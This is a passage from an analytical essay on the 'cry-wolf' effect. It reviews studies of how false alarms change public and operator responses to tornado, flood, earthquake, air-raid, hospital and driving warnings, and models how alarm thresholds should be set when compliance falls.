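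This makes sense because residents have no easy way to learn the official ratio. No one announces that a tornado warning was a false alarm, and a warning can count as correct without a resident seeing anything. According to Cho and Kurdzo's data, the average warning since late 2007 has covered 967 square kilometers, while a tornado in the second-weakest class damages about a third of a square kilometer. Someone at a random spot in the warned area would have roughly a 1 in 2,800 chance of being in its path. Even for the much larger tornadoes in the third-strongest class, the chance is about 1 in 165. Unless the local news reports a tornado, most correct warnings look much like false ones to people sheltering.

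People also mean different things by "false alarm". When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning for something that didn't happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7% thought of siren tests and malfunctions, which aren't counted in the official false alarm ratio.

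It is unclear whether the perceived false alarm ratio predicts behavior better than the actual one, because studies of the perceived ratio disagree. Trainor and colleagues found no effect on protective action. In the southeastern surveys, people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to have acted, with odds about 8% higher for each 10-point increase in the perceived ratio. Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study of Nebraska undergraduates, by Jauernic and van den Broeke, that found the opposite.

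*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Japan's Kyushu region, had results consistent with the Nebraska study. It compared residents' answers with the actual false alarm ratio for flood warnings in their municipality. People who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate, but this link was weaker among those who felt positive about false alarms, for instance because they were relieved to be safe. The actual and perceived ratios were again unrelated, whichever of several definitions of a correct warning the respondents used.

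In these surveys, perceived false alarms may affect how people respond to warnings, or how people respond may affect the false alarms they remember. Someone who stayed home during a flood warning has a reason to remember the warnings as unreliable. Someone who shelters during every tornado warning may remember the false ones better, which would explain the odd result from the Southeast. It's also doubtful that everyone there understood the question, because perceived false alarms and perceived accuracy were almost uncorrelated when they should have had a strong negative correlation.

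For choosing a threshold, the lack of a link between actual and perceived false alarm ratios matters more than the disagreement about perceptions. A designer can change only the actual ratio. If people's perceptions don't follow it, a higher threshold won't improve their response by changing those perceptions, even if perceptions strongly affect behavior. Better explanations of why a warning went out might help more.

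People may learn from false alarms without being able to estimate how many they have had. This would explain why the actual false alarm ratio predicted behavior in Trainor and colleagues' data but the perceived ratio didn't. However, other differences between the counties could produce the same pattern without any such learning.

### After a single false alarm

With hurricanes, researchers can follow the same people through more than one warning. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed 271 people at the entrances to grocery and discount stores in Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*).

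Evacuation rose from 42% for Bertha to 60% for Fran, and 76% of respondents made the same choice both times. But Fran was the stronger storm, so these results don't quite refute the cry-wolf effect. Perhaps 70% would have left for Fran if Bertha had never threatened them, and the survey had no comparison group that could rule this out.

When asked about the next hurricane, 21% of respondents said they wouldn't evacuate, but only a few of them gave false alarms as a reason. More of them thought their homes were safe, and 81% of this group had stayed put for both storms in 1996. Most undecided people said their decision would depend on the storm.

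Officials did lose credibility, according to Dow. Only 6% to 8% of people named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. But residents could check the storm's track on television, so they could distrust the governor and still decide to leave. Checking other sources is much less useful when a dam-failure siren gives people 90 minutes before the flood arrives, or an earthquake warning gives them a few seconds.

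On October 26, 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted over a million people. This was the country's first public earthquake warning, and it came after a year of near-daily missile alerts. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people shortly after the false alarm. Because the alert reached only part of the country, they could compare people who had received it with people who hadn't.

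Most people still intended to follow earthquake warnings, and support for receiving them remained strong, even for shaking strong enough to feel but too weak to do damage. However, respondents tolerated false earthquake warnings less than false missile alerts. One explanation is that missiles were a daily danger at the time while damaging earthquakes were rare, but the public may also judge the two kinds of false alarm differently.

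The geographical comparison gives this study a stronger design than the hurricane survey. But the study measured what people intended to do after one false alarm, and they may behave differently at night after ten false alarms. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that a single false alarm for a serious hazard destroys the public's response, but they can't rule out a loss of a few percentage points each time.

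### When real warnings lose their effect

People can also stop responding to warnings that are correct, which is usually called alert fatigue. It's easy to confuse with the cry-wolf effect because both reduce compliance after many warnings, but the remedies differ. More accurate warnings should reduce the cry-wolf effect even if their number stays the same, whereas alert fatigue comes from repetition, so correct warnings add to it too.

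The public's response to alerts can fade within a day during a disaster. Wildfires in Chile's Valparaíso region killed 137 people in February 2024. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025), in *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response*, used data from 580,000 devices to track how many phones were connected to local towers. Connections fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first evacuation alert, sent at 4:45 p.m. on February 2. Later alerts had less effect, and the first one the next morning had no visible effect.

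Elejalde and colleagues suggest alert fatigue as a possible reason. False alarms can't be the main reason, since the fires were real. But people may instead have needed the second day's alerts less, because they had already moved or could see where the fire was. An earlier version of the paper, *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, breaks the results down by income. High-income areas responded again on the second day, while low-income areas showed no noticeable change, so some of the response doesn't show in the average.

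Even the first drop is hard to attribute to the alert alone, because connections also fell by 64% to 90%, depending on income, in areas that received no alert. Some residents had probably seen the smoke or heard from friends. A tower also loses its connections when it loses power, even if nobody has left.

The evidence from Ukraine covers a much longer period. According to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine*, researchers used location data from 17 million mobile devices to measure how people responded to more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. They estimated that the public's response prevented as many as 45% of casualties in the first few months of the war. The response then weakened, and they estimated that a stronger one could have prevented 8% to 15% of casualties.

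The researchers attribute the decline to people getting used to the risk. They don't show that false alarms caused it, though a person who hears many alerts and sees few explosions could be affected by both. Some of the decline may also reflect a reasonable choice, because going to a shelter several times a day for months is a far greater burden than going once, and people still have to work and sleep.

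People responded much more strongly to alerts on days when the government made special announcements about the war. This suggests that at least part of the lost response can be recovered without changing the threshold. Because the announcements did not make the alerts more accurate, it is also less likely that a simple loss of faith in the alerts fully explains the lost response.

Tornado warnings may be too rare to cause alert fatigue. Lim and colleagues found that the number of warnings in a county didn't predict whether people took action. But getting 13 warnings in five years is very different from getting air-raid alerts every day, and a threshold that suits tornado warnings could exhaust people if it were used for air-raid alerts.

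Some people go further and turn off alerts on their phones. This does more lasting damage than ignoring an alert, because they will also miss warnings after the system improves. If each false alarm led 1% of the remaining users to opt out permanently, 20 false alarms would remove 18% of them. The 1% rate is hypothetical, and good data on opt-outs are scarce. The support for alerts in the Israeli survey is encouraging, but people who approve of a warning system may still silence it at night.

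### How large an effect to assume

The tornado studies are the only ones here that give a usable estimate of how the response changes with the false alarm ratio. To compare them, suppose that half of the public responds to a warning and the false alarm ratio then rises by 10 points:

| Study and measure | Estimated effect of 10 more points | Share responding, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, any action | Odds 4% higher (2% lower to 11% higher) | 51% (50% to 53%) |
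| Cho and Kurdzo, casualties | 6% more casualties (3% to 9%) | 48% (46% to 49%) |
| Trainor and colleagues, any action | Odds 18% lower (6% to 29% lower) | 45% (42% to 48%) |
| Trainor and colleagues, shelter rather than nothing | Odds 39% lower (22% to 52% lower) | 38% (33% to 44%) |

The casualty row depends on the extra assumption that warnings prevent casualties in proportion to the number of people who respond. In Cho and Kurdzo's model, a warning reduces expected casualties by about 56% before rounding down, and raising the false alarm ratio by 10 percentage points shrinks that reduction to 53%. The warning loses about 5% of its benefit, which would correspond to compliance falling from 50% to 48%.

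Simmons and Sutter's estimates probably imply a larger loss, but the conversion depends on how much the ratio varied between their areas. If the standard deviation was 14 points, as it was between the southeastern counties, their results for deaths would mean that roughly 42% to 47% of people respond.

In this example, a designer can reasonably assume that compliance falls by anywhere from zero to five percentage points, with two or three as a central guess. In a model that uses odds, this means that each percentage point added to the false alarm ratio lowers the log-odds of compliance by 0 to 0.02, with 0.01 as the central value. The 12-point loss from the sheltering result is worth including as a stress test, but it would be a poor basis for the main calculation because it comes from 17 events and conflicts with a much larger survey.

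These numbers come from tornado warnings in places where most warnings are already false. Applying them to a system whose false alarm ratio might rise from 5% to 50% would be guesswork, because the first few false alarms could matter more or less than later ones. The numbers also don't cover a siren that keeps malfunctioning, as Carnation's did.

They also don't include trust lost through missed events. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond. A higher threshold, meant to protect trust by reducing false alarms, could therefore lose some of it by missing more events.

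## What false alarms do to people who work with automated alarms

A hospital nurse may hear more alarms in a shift than a county gets tornado warnings in ten years, and usually finds out within minutes whether each one was real. People who work with alarms therefore have a much better chance than the public of learning how reliable their system is.

Many laboratory experiments on false alarms build on the work of the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and threatened them again. The second threat frightened them less, and he named this loss of credibility the false alarm effect. In the experiments collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984), he varied the pace of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and tried to restore credibility by explaining the cancellations. When volunteers could protect themselves at any point in a three-minute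 series of warnings, most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began.

However, a canceled shock differs from a false alarm because the experimenter controlled the danger. A cancellation was evidence that the experimenter might not go through with the shock next time, whereas a smoke detector going off over burnt toast is not evidence about whether the next fire will be real.

### Answering alarms as often as they are right

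Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern known as probability matching. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none. Bliss also reports in his doctoral dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed the response rate only modestly.

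Probability matching would produce a much stronger cry-wolf effect than the tornado studies suggest. If people comply with alarms at the rate the alarms are correct, raising the false alarm ratio by 10 percentage points lowers compliance by 10 points, compared with zero to five points for tornado warnings.

Matching is also an expensive strategy. Suppose a share $q$ of alarms is true, answering an alarm costs $C$, and ignoring a true one costs $L$. Someone who answers every alarm pays $C$ each time, and someone who answers none pays $qL$ on average. A person who matches answers a share $q$ of the alarms and skips the rest, of which a share $q$ are real, so the average cost is

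$$qC + (1-q)\,qL.$$

Here is the cost per alarm if answering costs $1 and ignoring a true alarm costs $20:

| Share of alarms that are true | Answer all | Answer none | Match | Real events ignored by matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1 | $5 | $4.00 | 75% |
| 50% | $1 | $10 | $5.50 | 50% |
| 75% | $1 | $15 | $4.50 | 25% |

Every alarm in the table is worth answering, because even a 25% chance of a real event is well above the cost-loss ratio of 5%. Matching costs $(1-q)(qL-C)$ more than answering them all, and this difference grows with $L$. If $q$ fell below $C/L$, matching would still be a mistake, because it would then be best to answer none of the alarms.

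All this assumes that the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. Someone who can check alarms against a gauge might answer only a quarter of them and still catch every real event, if they choose the right ones. So a low response rate doesn't necessarily mean people are missing real events.

### Why false alarms can make people distrust silence

According to Meyer's analysis, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They had 32 students keep a drifting target centered with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the trials.

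One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The remaining two groups each had an alarm that made 32 errors in 80 trials. One of these alarms caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. In the bell-curve model, these two alarms could be the same detector set to a low and a high threshold, so the comparison isolates the effect of the threshold better than the one by Wiczorek and colleagues, whose cues also differed in overall quality.

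| Group | Seconds to respond after a true alarm | Overall detection ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect alarm | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Alarm with missed events | 0.37 | 2.61 |
| Alarm with false alarms | 1.69 | 2.04 |

Missed events did not reduce compliance. When the alarm that missed most failures sounded, students responded as fast as those with a perfect alarm. False alarms made students slower and less accurate than those with no alarm. Students who got false alarms still paid attention to the alarm, reporting a failure after 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, which suggests that they checked the gauge first and lost time doing so.

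Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well students tracked the target before any alarm or failure. Average tracking error was 243 in the group with false alarms and 182 in the group with missed events, compared with 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, but false alarms clearly made tracking worse. The students in the false-alarm group had no reason to watch the gauge while the alarm was silent, since it never missed a failure.

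The students may have had a good reason to check the gauge early. Their alarm sounded in nine trials out of ten and was wrong almost half the time, so an early check would help them judge the alarm they expected. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but pointed out that these students responded more slowly, not faster. But people who verify every alarm will be slow anyway, and the students couldn't know at the start of a trial that the alarm would stay silent. The experiment therefore can't fully separate lost reliance on the alarm from sensible preparation.

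Wiczorek and colleagues found the same pattern even though they told students after each trial whether they had been right, which made both kinds of error equally visible. This counts against another suggestion, that people regard the whole system as unreliable because they notice its false alarms more than its missed events. The researchers suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, in which case any doubt about the system would make them check more.

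### Treating both errors as one

A simpler explanation is that many people don't distinguish between false alarms and missed events. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) found evidence for this in an experiment with 207 people and no annoying alarms. Each participant stood to lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball, and could pay $5 for full protection. They could also bid for a hint about the ball's color, which came from a "gremlin" chosen at random from a group whose makeup they knew. Some gremlins were honest, some always said "black" and some always said "white", so the mix determined the rates of false alarms and missed events.

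With base rate $\pi$, false positive rate $f$ and miss rate $m$, the value $V$ of a useful hint to someone who cares only about average winnings changes as follows:

$$\frac{dV}{df} = -(1-\pi)\,C, \qquad \frac{dV}{dm} = -\pi\,(L-C).$$

When black balls are rare, there are more chances for a false positive, so false positives should matter more. At a base rate of 10%, raising the false positive rate by 10 percentage points should lower a bid by 45 cents, while raising the miss rate by 10 points should lower it by 15 cents. At a base rate of 50%, the drops should be 25 and 75 cents. But participants lowered their bids about equally for both errors at every base rate.

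If a group contained honest gremlins and one that always said "black", a hint of "white" could only have come from an honest gremlin, so the ball was certainly white. But 28% of participants bought protection after that hint, compared with 5% when every gremlin was honest. This is the same mistake as distrusting the silence of an alarm that never misses. When participants explained their decisions, 70 of 206 mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins, and some said they had bought protection whenever there was a dishonest gremlin of either kind.

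The participants read the error rates off a screen, which is different from working with an alarm for months but much like what a hospital manager does when choosing a monitor. When base rates were low, participants paid about 61 cents too much for hints whose only errors were false positives. A manager who made this mistake would buy a monitor with too many false alarms, and the nurses would have to deal with them.

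### When a weak aid is worse than none

An alarm gives people extra information, so it can't hurt anyone who gives it the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much it can help. If a person can detect danger with sensitivity $d'_H$ and a yes-or-no aid has sensitivity $d'_A$, the best they can achieve together is approximately

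$$d' \approx \sqrt{d_H'^2 + d_A'^2 - 0.3\,d'_H d'_A}.$$

A person and an automated aid that each have a $d'$ of 1 reach about 1.3 together. If the aid's $d'$ is only 0.5, the exact calculation gives 1.08, hardly better than the person alone. These are upper limits because they assume that the person and the aid use unrelated evidence. Fog that obscures a driver's view, for example, may well obscure the car camera's view too.

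The right weight depends on the aid's hit rate $h$ and false positive rate $f$. A person should accept weaker evidence of danger after an alarm than after silence, by a factor of

$$\frac{h\,(1-f)}{f\,(1-h)}.$$

For an aid with a hit rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, this factor is 2.25. Many people would treat such an alarm as far stronger evidence than that. The following table shows the model's results for a person with a $d'$ of 1 who uses an aid with a $d'$ of 0.5, when half of all cases are dangerous and both errors are equally bad. The weight is the change in the person's threshold divided by the correct change.

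| Weight given to the aid | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 69.1% |
| 1 (correct) | 70.5% |
| 2 | 69.4% |
| 3 | 66.9% |
| 5 | 62.2% |
| Always obeys it | 59.9% |

A person who ignores this aid loses only 1.4 percentage points, while one who trusts it three times too much loses 3.6 points and does worse than with no aid. When the aid is much better than the person, trusting it too little does more harm than trusting it too much.

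Meyer and Kuchar's review of earlier experiments found that people tended to give good aids too little weight and worthless ones too much. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports that students controlling a simulated production process kept responding to warnings that carried no information until the end of the experiment. These warnings were particularly hard to ignore when the display combined them with the measurement the students were judging.

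A cry-wolf effect can therefore improve people's decisions if it leads them to stop following an aid that is worse than their own judgment. However, Meyer and Kuchar mention benefits of alarms that their model leaves out, such as sparing people constant monitoring, and even a weak alarm might help a tired operator.

### Two driving experiments

A driver who hears a siren late may block an ambulance, so some cars can now warn of an approaching emergency vehicle. These alerts are based on the vehicle's most probable route, so they are false if it goes another way. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, tested the effect of such false alerts on 80 people in a driving simulator. Each driver got three alerts in half an hour, each about 18 seconds before the emergency vehicle was due to pass. The second alert was false for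 half the drivers, and the first was false for the rest.

Drivers whose first alert was true delayed the emergency vehicle by an average of 1.58 seconds, while those who had already had one false alert delayed it by 8.45 seconds the first time it really came. By the final alert, when both groups had experienced one true alert and one false one, the delays were 3.6 and 3.95 seconds, which was not a statistically significant difference.

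Drivers whose last alert had been false were no slower than those whose last alert had been true, which suggests that the most recent alarm didn't matter most. The result fits a simpler kind of learning, in which people keep a rough count of true and false alarms. A driver who has had only one alert, a false one, has only seen the system fail, while a driver who has had one of each has the same record whichever came first.

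The drivers also didn't know beforehand that the experiment involved emergency vehicle alerts. Drivers whose first alert was true saw what it was for, while the others got a message to make way and then saw nothing happen. Some of the seven-second difference may come from confusion about the alert rather than distrust. Three alerts are also too few to show what happens after months of driving.

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed young drivers short dashcam clips and asked them to spot hazards that would need an immediate response. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and beeps warned of 80% of the hazards. The beeps sped up responses by as much as 400 milliseconds, and helped even when they came a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared. Drivers still used the warnings even though some hazards came without one.

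The second experiment added clips without hazards, which made false alarms possible. The beep, or its absence, was right 80% of the time for one group of drivers and 50% of the time, no better than chance, for the other. Neither group spotted hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. The data favored no effect over an effect by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy.

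Drivers should have followed the 80% beeps more than the 50% ones under either a simple cry-wolf account or probability matching. Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate only a certain number of false alarms in a session, whatever the ratio. Even the better system gave 20 false alarms, while earlier simulator studies that found little harm used eight or fewer. But the two experiments also differed in how often hazards appeared. Every clip in the first had a hazard, compared with only half the clips in the second. Any beep in the first experiment was therefore more useful for a reason unrelated to false alarms, because drivers could treat it as a signal to look for a hazard that was certainly there.

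The drivers may also have had little to gain from the beeps. They were right about 93% of the time overall. If they were equally accurate on clips with and without hazards, their $d'$ was about 3, compared with 1.7 for the better beeps. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, the best accuracy they could then have reached with the beeps was about 94%. Ignoring the beeps therefore barely reduced these drivers' accuracy, though it may have slowed their responses. A distracted driver on a real road would probably benefit more from the warning.

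### Alarms at the bedside

Hospital monitors produce far more false alarms than any of these experiments. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues used video to observe 36 nurses for 210 hours. About 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these nonactionable alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm.

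Alarm fatigue could explain this result, but so could workload, because a busy nurse with unstable patients will both hear more alarms and take longer to reach them. Bonafide and colleagues accounted for more of the differences in workload and patient condition in a larger study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017). In 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 children, 50 of the 11,745 alarms required action. This time, the number of recent unnecessary alarms did not predict how quickly nurses responded.

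The type of alarm mattered much more. Nurses took a median of 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They also responded about twice as fast if one of the patient's earlier alarms had required treatment. So the nurses used what they knew about the patient and the alarm to decide where to go first, rather than distrusting all alarms equally. Response times also grew by about 15% with each hour of the shift, which seems more likely to come from tiredness or a growing workload than from a judgment about the monitor.

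Nurses could hardly have answered every alarm. The videos contain about 21 alarms an hour, so at two minutes a visit, a nurse would have spent 43 minutes of every hour answering them, and nearly all of those visits would have been unnecessary.

### Mistrust or correct inference?

Under the cost-loss rule, ignoring an alarm is the right decision if the chance that it is real is below C/L. If the designer set the threshold using the same rule and costs, no alarm should sound when the chance is that low. So if an operator is right to ignore alarms, their costs usually differ from those the designer assumed.

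Designers can easily forget to account for the attention that alarms take. Walking to a bedside may be almost no trouble on a quiet night, but on a busy one it means leaving another patient. Each alarm can be worth answering on its own even when answering all of them is not. Weibull and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which participants who answered every alarm, or none, said this let them concentrate on their main task. They may have given up some accuracy on the alarms to save the effort of judging each one.

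Much of the behavior in these studies is a reasonable response to poor alarms. Dixon's students checked the gauge before reacting, drivers regained their trust after a true alert, and nurses hurried to the alarms most likely to matter. But correct inference can't explain why people respond to alarms at a rate that matches how often they are true, when they have no way to pick out the true ones, or why people buy protection after a hint that proves they are safe. People seem fairly good at learning that a system makes mistakes, but rather bad at learning what each kind of mistake implies.

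The right remedy depends on why operators ignore an alarm. If the alarm is uninformative, training them to trust it will make their decisions worse, and the designer needs to improve the detector or change the threshold. If they have misunderstood a good alarm, better information could help. Song and Wolfe cite research in which drivers kept complying more after "unnecessary" alarms, where they could see a plausible reason for the warning, than after alarms with no apparent cause. Giving operators such a reason would not change the false alarm ratio.

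Switching an alarm off is harder to defend than ignoring it selectively, because an operator who hears an alarm and doubts it can still check a gauge or call a colleague. Ugarov and colleagues recall that the Deepwater Horizon oil rig's general safety alarm was switched off before the 2010 blowout that killed 11 workers, to keep false alarms from waking people at 3 a.m. The crew may have been right that any particular night alarm was probably false, but with the alarm off, nothing would prompt sleeping workers to check.

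## The best threshold when false alarms reduce the response

The best threshold doesn't change just because some people ignore warnings. Suppose a fixed share $q$ of people follow every warning. If the probability of the event is $p$, the expected loss is $pL$ without a warning and $qC + (1-q)pL$ with one. The warning therefore reduces the expected loss by $q(pL - C)$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above $C/L$, for any $q$ above zero. A siren that a third of a town obeys should sound at the same probability as one that everybody obeys, though it will reduce the expected loss by only a third as much.

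The threshold needs to move only if it affects compliance. Write $t$ for the threshold, $q(t)$ for the share of people who comply, and $S(t)$ for what the warnings would save if everyone did. The actual saving is $q(t)\,S(t)$, which is greatest where

$$\frac{q'(t)}{q(t)} = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}.$$

At the best threshold, a slight increase would raise compliance by the same percentage as it would reduce the full-compliance saving, $S$. Because $S$ peaks at C/L and is flat there, a small increase above C/L barely reduces it. Some increase is therefore worthwhile if it raises compliance at all, but it is much harder to say how large the increase should be.

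### Compliance equal to the threshold

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) works out the simplest case, starting with the fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, to save three sheep worth $200 each. Responding therefore costs $60 and can save $600, a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. The boy should cry wolf when the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, so up to 90% of his cries could be false. The villagers stopped responding when about two in three of his cries were false.

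Suppose the forecast probabilities are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Days below the threshold bring no warning and contribute $Lt^2/2$ to the average cost. Days above it contribute $qC(1-t) + (1-q)L(1-t^2)/2$. Adding the two and dividing by $L$ gives the expected cost per unit of loss, with $c = C/L$:

$$J = \frac12 + q\left[c(1-t) - \frac{1-t^2}{2}\right].$$

Roulston and Smith then assume that compliance equals the threshold, so $q = t$. If warnings go out at 30%, 30% of people respond. Setting the derivative of $J$ to zero gives $3t^2 - 4ct + 2c - 1 = 0$, and the solution that minimizes the cost is

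$$t^* = \frac{2c + \sqrt{4c^2 - 6c + 3}}{3}.$$

Even if protection costs almost nothing, this threshold is $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58. The villagers' ratio of 0.1 gives these results:

| Assumption | Threshold | Share complying | False alarm ratio | Cost per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | – | – | – | 0.50 |
| Everyone complies | 0.10 | 100% | 45% | 0.095 |
| Compliance equals threshold | 0.10 | 10% | 45% | 0.46 |
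| Compliance equals threshold | 0.59 | 59% | 21% | 0.33 |

With intolerant users, the cost-loss threshold captures only 10% of the saving that full compliance would bring, while the higher threshold captures 41%.

However, this large shift depends on an extreme assumption. With evenly spread forecasts, the false alarm ratio is $(1-t)/2$, so $q = t$ means compliance falls by two percentage points for each point the false alarm ratio rises. This decline is twice as steep as the probability matching in Bliss's alarm experiments and about eight times the central estimate from the tornado studies. If people matched probabilities instead, the best threshold would be about 0.37, and using it would cut the cost only from 0.28 to 0.25.

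Evenly spread forecasts also imply that the event happens on half of all days. Villagers who ignored the boy and guarded the sheep every day would have a loss of 0.10, much lower than 0.33.

### Rare events and very intolerant users

In a more general model, Roulston and Smith let compliance be $q = t^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ measures intolerance of false alarms. Everyone complies when $\lambda$ is 0, and compliance equals the threshold when $\lambda$ is 1. They also let the frequency of each probability fall exponentially as the probability rises.

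Users with a very low cost-loss ratio, mild intolerance and frequent events gained the most from a higher threshold. With $c = 0.01$ and $\lambda$ around 0.2, raising the threshold from 0.01 to about 0.30 cut total costs by more than half. With $c = 0.1$, raising it saved at most about 30%, and with $c = 0.5$ the threshold hardly affected costs.

The gains shrink quickly when events are rare. The following figures apply their formula to an event that happens on about 10% of days, for users with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1:

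| $\lambda$ | Best threshold | Compliance at 0.10 | Compliance at best threshold | Losses saved at 0.10 | Losses saved at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 63% | 65% | 23% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 10% | 20% | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.1% | 6% | 0.04% | 0.5% |

Users with $\lambda = 3$ respond in useful numbers only to near-certain warnings, but forecasts above 40% come on fewer than 2% of days. A threshold high enough to get these users to respond would therefore produce almost no warnings. Changing the threshold also does little for tolerant users, because the ordinary one already suits them.

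These gains are small as shares of total losses, but the improvement at $\lambda = 1$ is close to half when measured against the losses that the warnings prevent. A forecaster who can't change the weather or how the public responds might reasonably care about the second measure.

At the time, the UK Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather at a probability of 60%, far above the usual cost-loss ratios for such weather. Roulston and Smith suggest that intolerance of false alarms might justify this. But for events that rare, a 60% threshold implies a $\lambda$ of perhaps more than 3, and at such values the best threshold reduces total costs by less than 5%. So the model justifies the 60% threshold only if the public is so intolerant of false alarms that the warnings would do little good.

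Another weakness of the formula is that it bases compliance only on the threshold, which people never see, rather than on the false alarms they experience. At a threshold of 0.20, the false alarm ratio is 40% with evenly spread forecasts and 70% in the rare-event example, but the formula gives the same compliance in both cases.

### Using the measured effect

Roulston and Smith admit that $\lambda$, and even the form of the relationship, is "poorly understood". They point out that people watch their neighbors before evacuating, so a town's compliance may not be the sum of independent decisions. This objection is serious if a designer picks one value of $\lambda$ and reads off a threshold, but less so if the designer tries the plausible range and checks how much the threshold changes.

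The tornado studies suggested that each point added to the false alarm ratio lowers the log-odds of compliance by 0 to 0.02, with 0.01 as a central value and about 0.05 as a stress test. Take the detector from the earlier examples, again with an event in 1 of every 1,000 cases and a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. Suppose half of the users comply at the ordinary threshold. Maximizing $q(t)\,S(t)$ gives:

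| Log-odds lost per point | Best threshold | False alarm ratio | Compliance | Events caught, of 100 | Caught and acted on | Extra saving from moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 64% | 50% | 58 | 29 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 55% | 52% | 53 | 28 | 2% |
| 0.02 | 0.22 | 45% | 59% | 47 | 28 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 38% | 78% | 43 | 34 | 34% |

With the central estimate, the best threshold rises by half, but using it adds only 2% to the saving. In the two middle rows, the higher threshold protects slightly fewer people from the event, and the extra saving comes from fewer wasted actions. An agency that cares mainly about lives would have little reason to raise its threshold unless it found the stress test credible.

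The size of $\lambda$ matters a great deal at the high end of the range but less than it seems in the middle, because there the saving changes slowly near the best threshold.

### Trust as a stock

In the models so far, compliance depends on a long-run average, so a chance run of false alarms has no effect. People who have just had three false alarms may respond differently from people who had three in ten years.

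*Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) had already made the response depend on people's memory of earlier alerts. Its method combines models of the signals, the response and the consequences, and weighs false alerts against lead time, the time between a warning and the event. For example, smoke builds up gradually, so a detector set to go off at denser smoke gives fewer false alarms but leaves people less time to get out. In the cost-loss rule's terms, a higher threshold can reduce the fraction $e$ of the loss that protective action prevents. Roulston and Smith's model leaves out this effect, so it probably overstates the case for a high threshold wherever danger builds up gradually.

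Paté-Cornell (2004) adds in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that missed events also reduce trust, and that choosing any threshold requires a value judgment about false alarms and missed events.

Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, built a flood model in which trust rises and falls with each warning. Every year a river reaches some peak flow, and an imperfect forecast gives the probability that it will overtop the levee. If that probability reaches the threshold, a warning goes out. Trust $T$, on a scale from 0 to 1, then changes as follows:

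$$T_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} T + 0.1 & \text{after a correct warning} \\ T - 0.1 & \text{after a false alarm} \\ T - 0.1 & \text{after a missed flood} \\ T & \text{after a correct silence.} \end{cases}$$

Preparedness is the average of trust and the community's memory of past floods, which jumps after a damaging flood and otherwise halves every 25 years. When a warning is correct, preparedness $P$ multiplies the damage by $0.2^P$. A fully prepared town suffers 20% of the damage, a half-prepared town 45%, and an unprepared town all of it.

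In one simulated history, a series of false alarms between years 430 and 440 eliminated most of the trust in warnings. A severe flood in year 452 then did more damage than in a version of the model that leaves out trust, even though the warning was correct.

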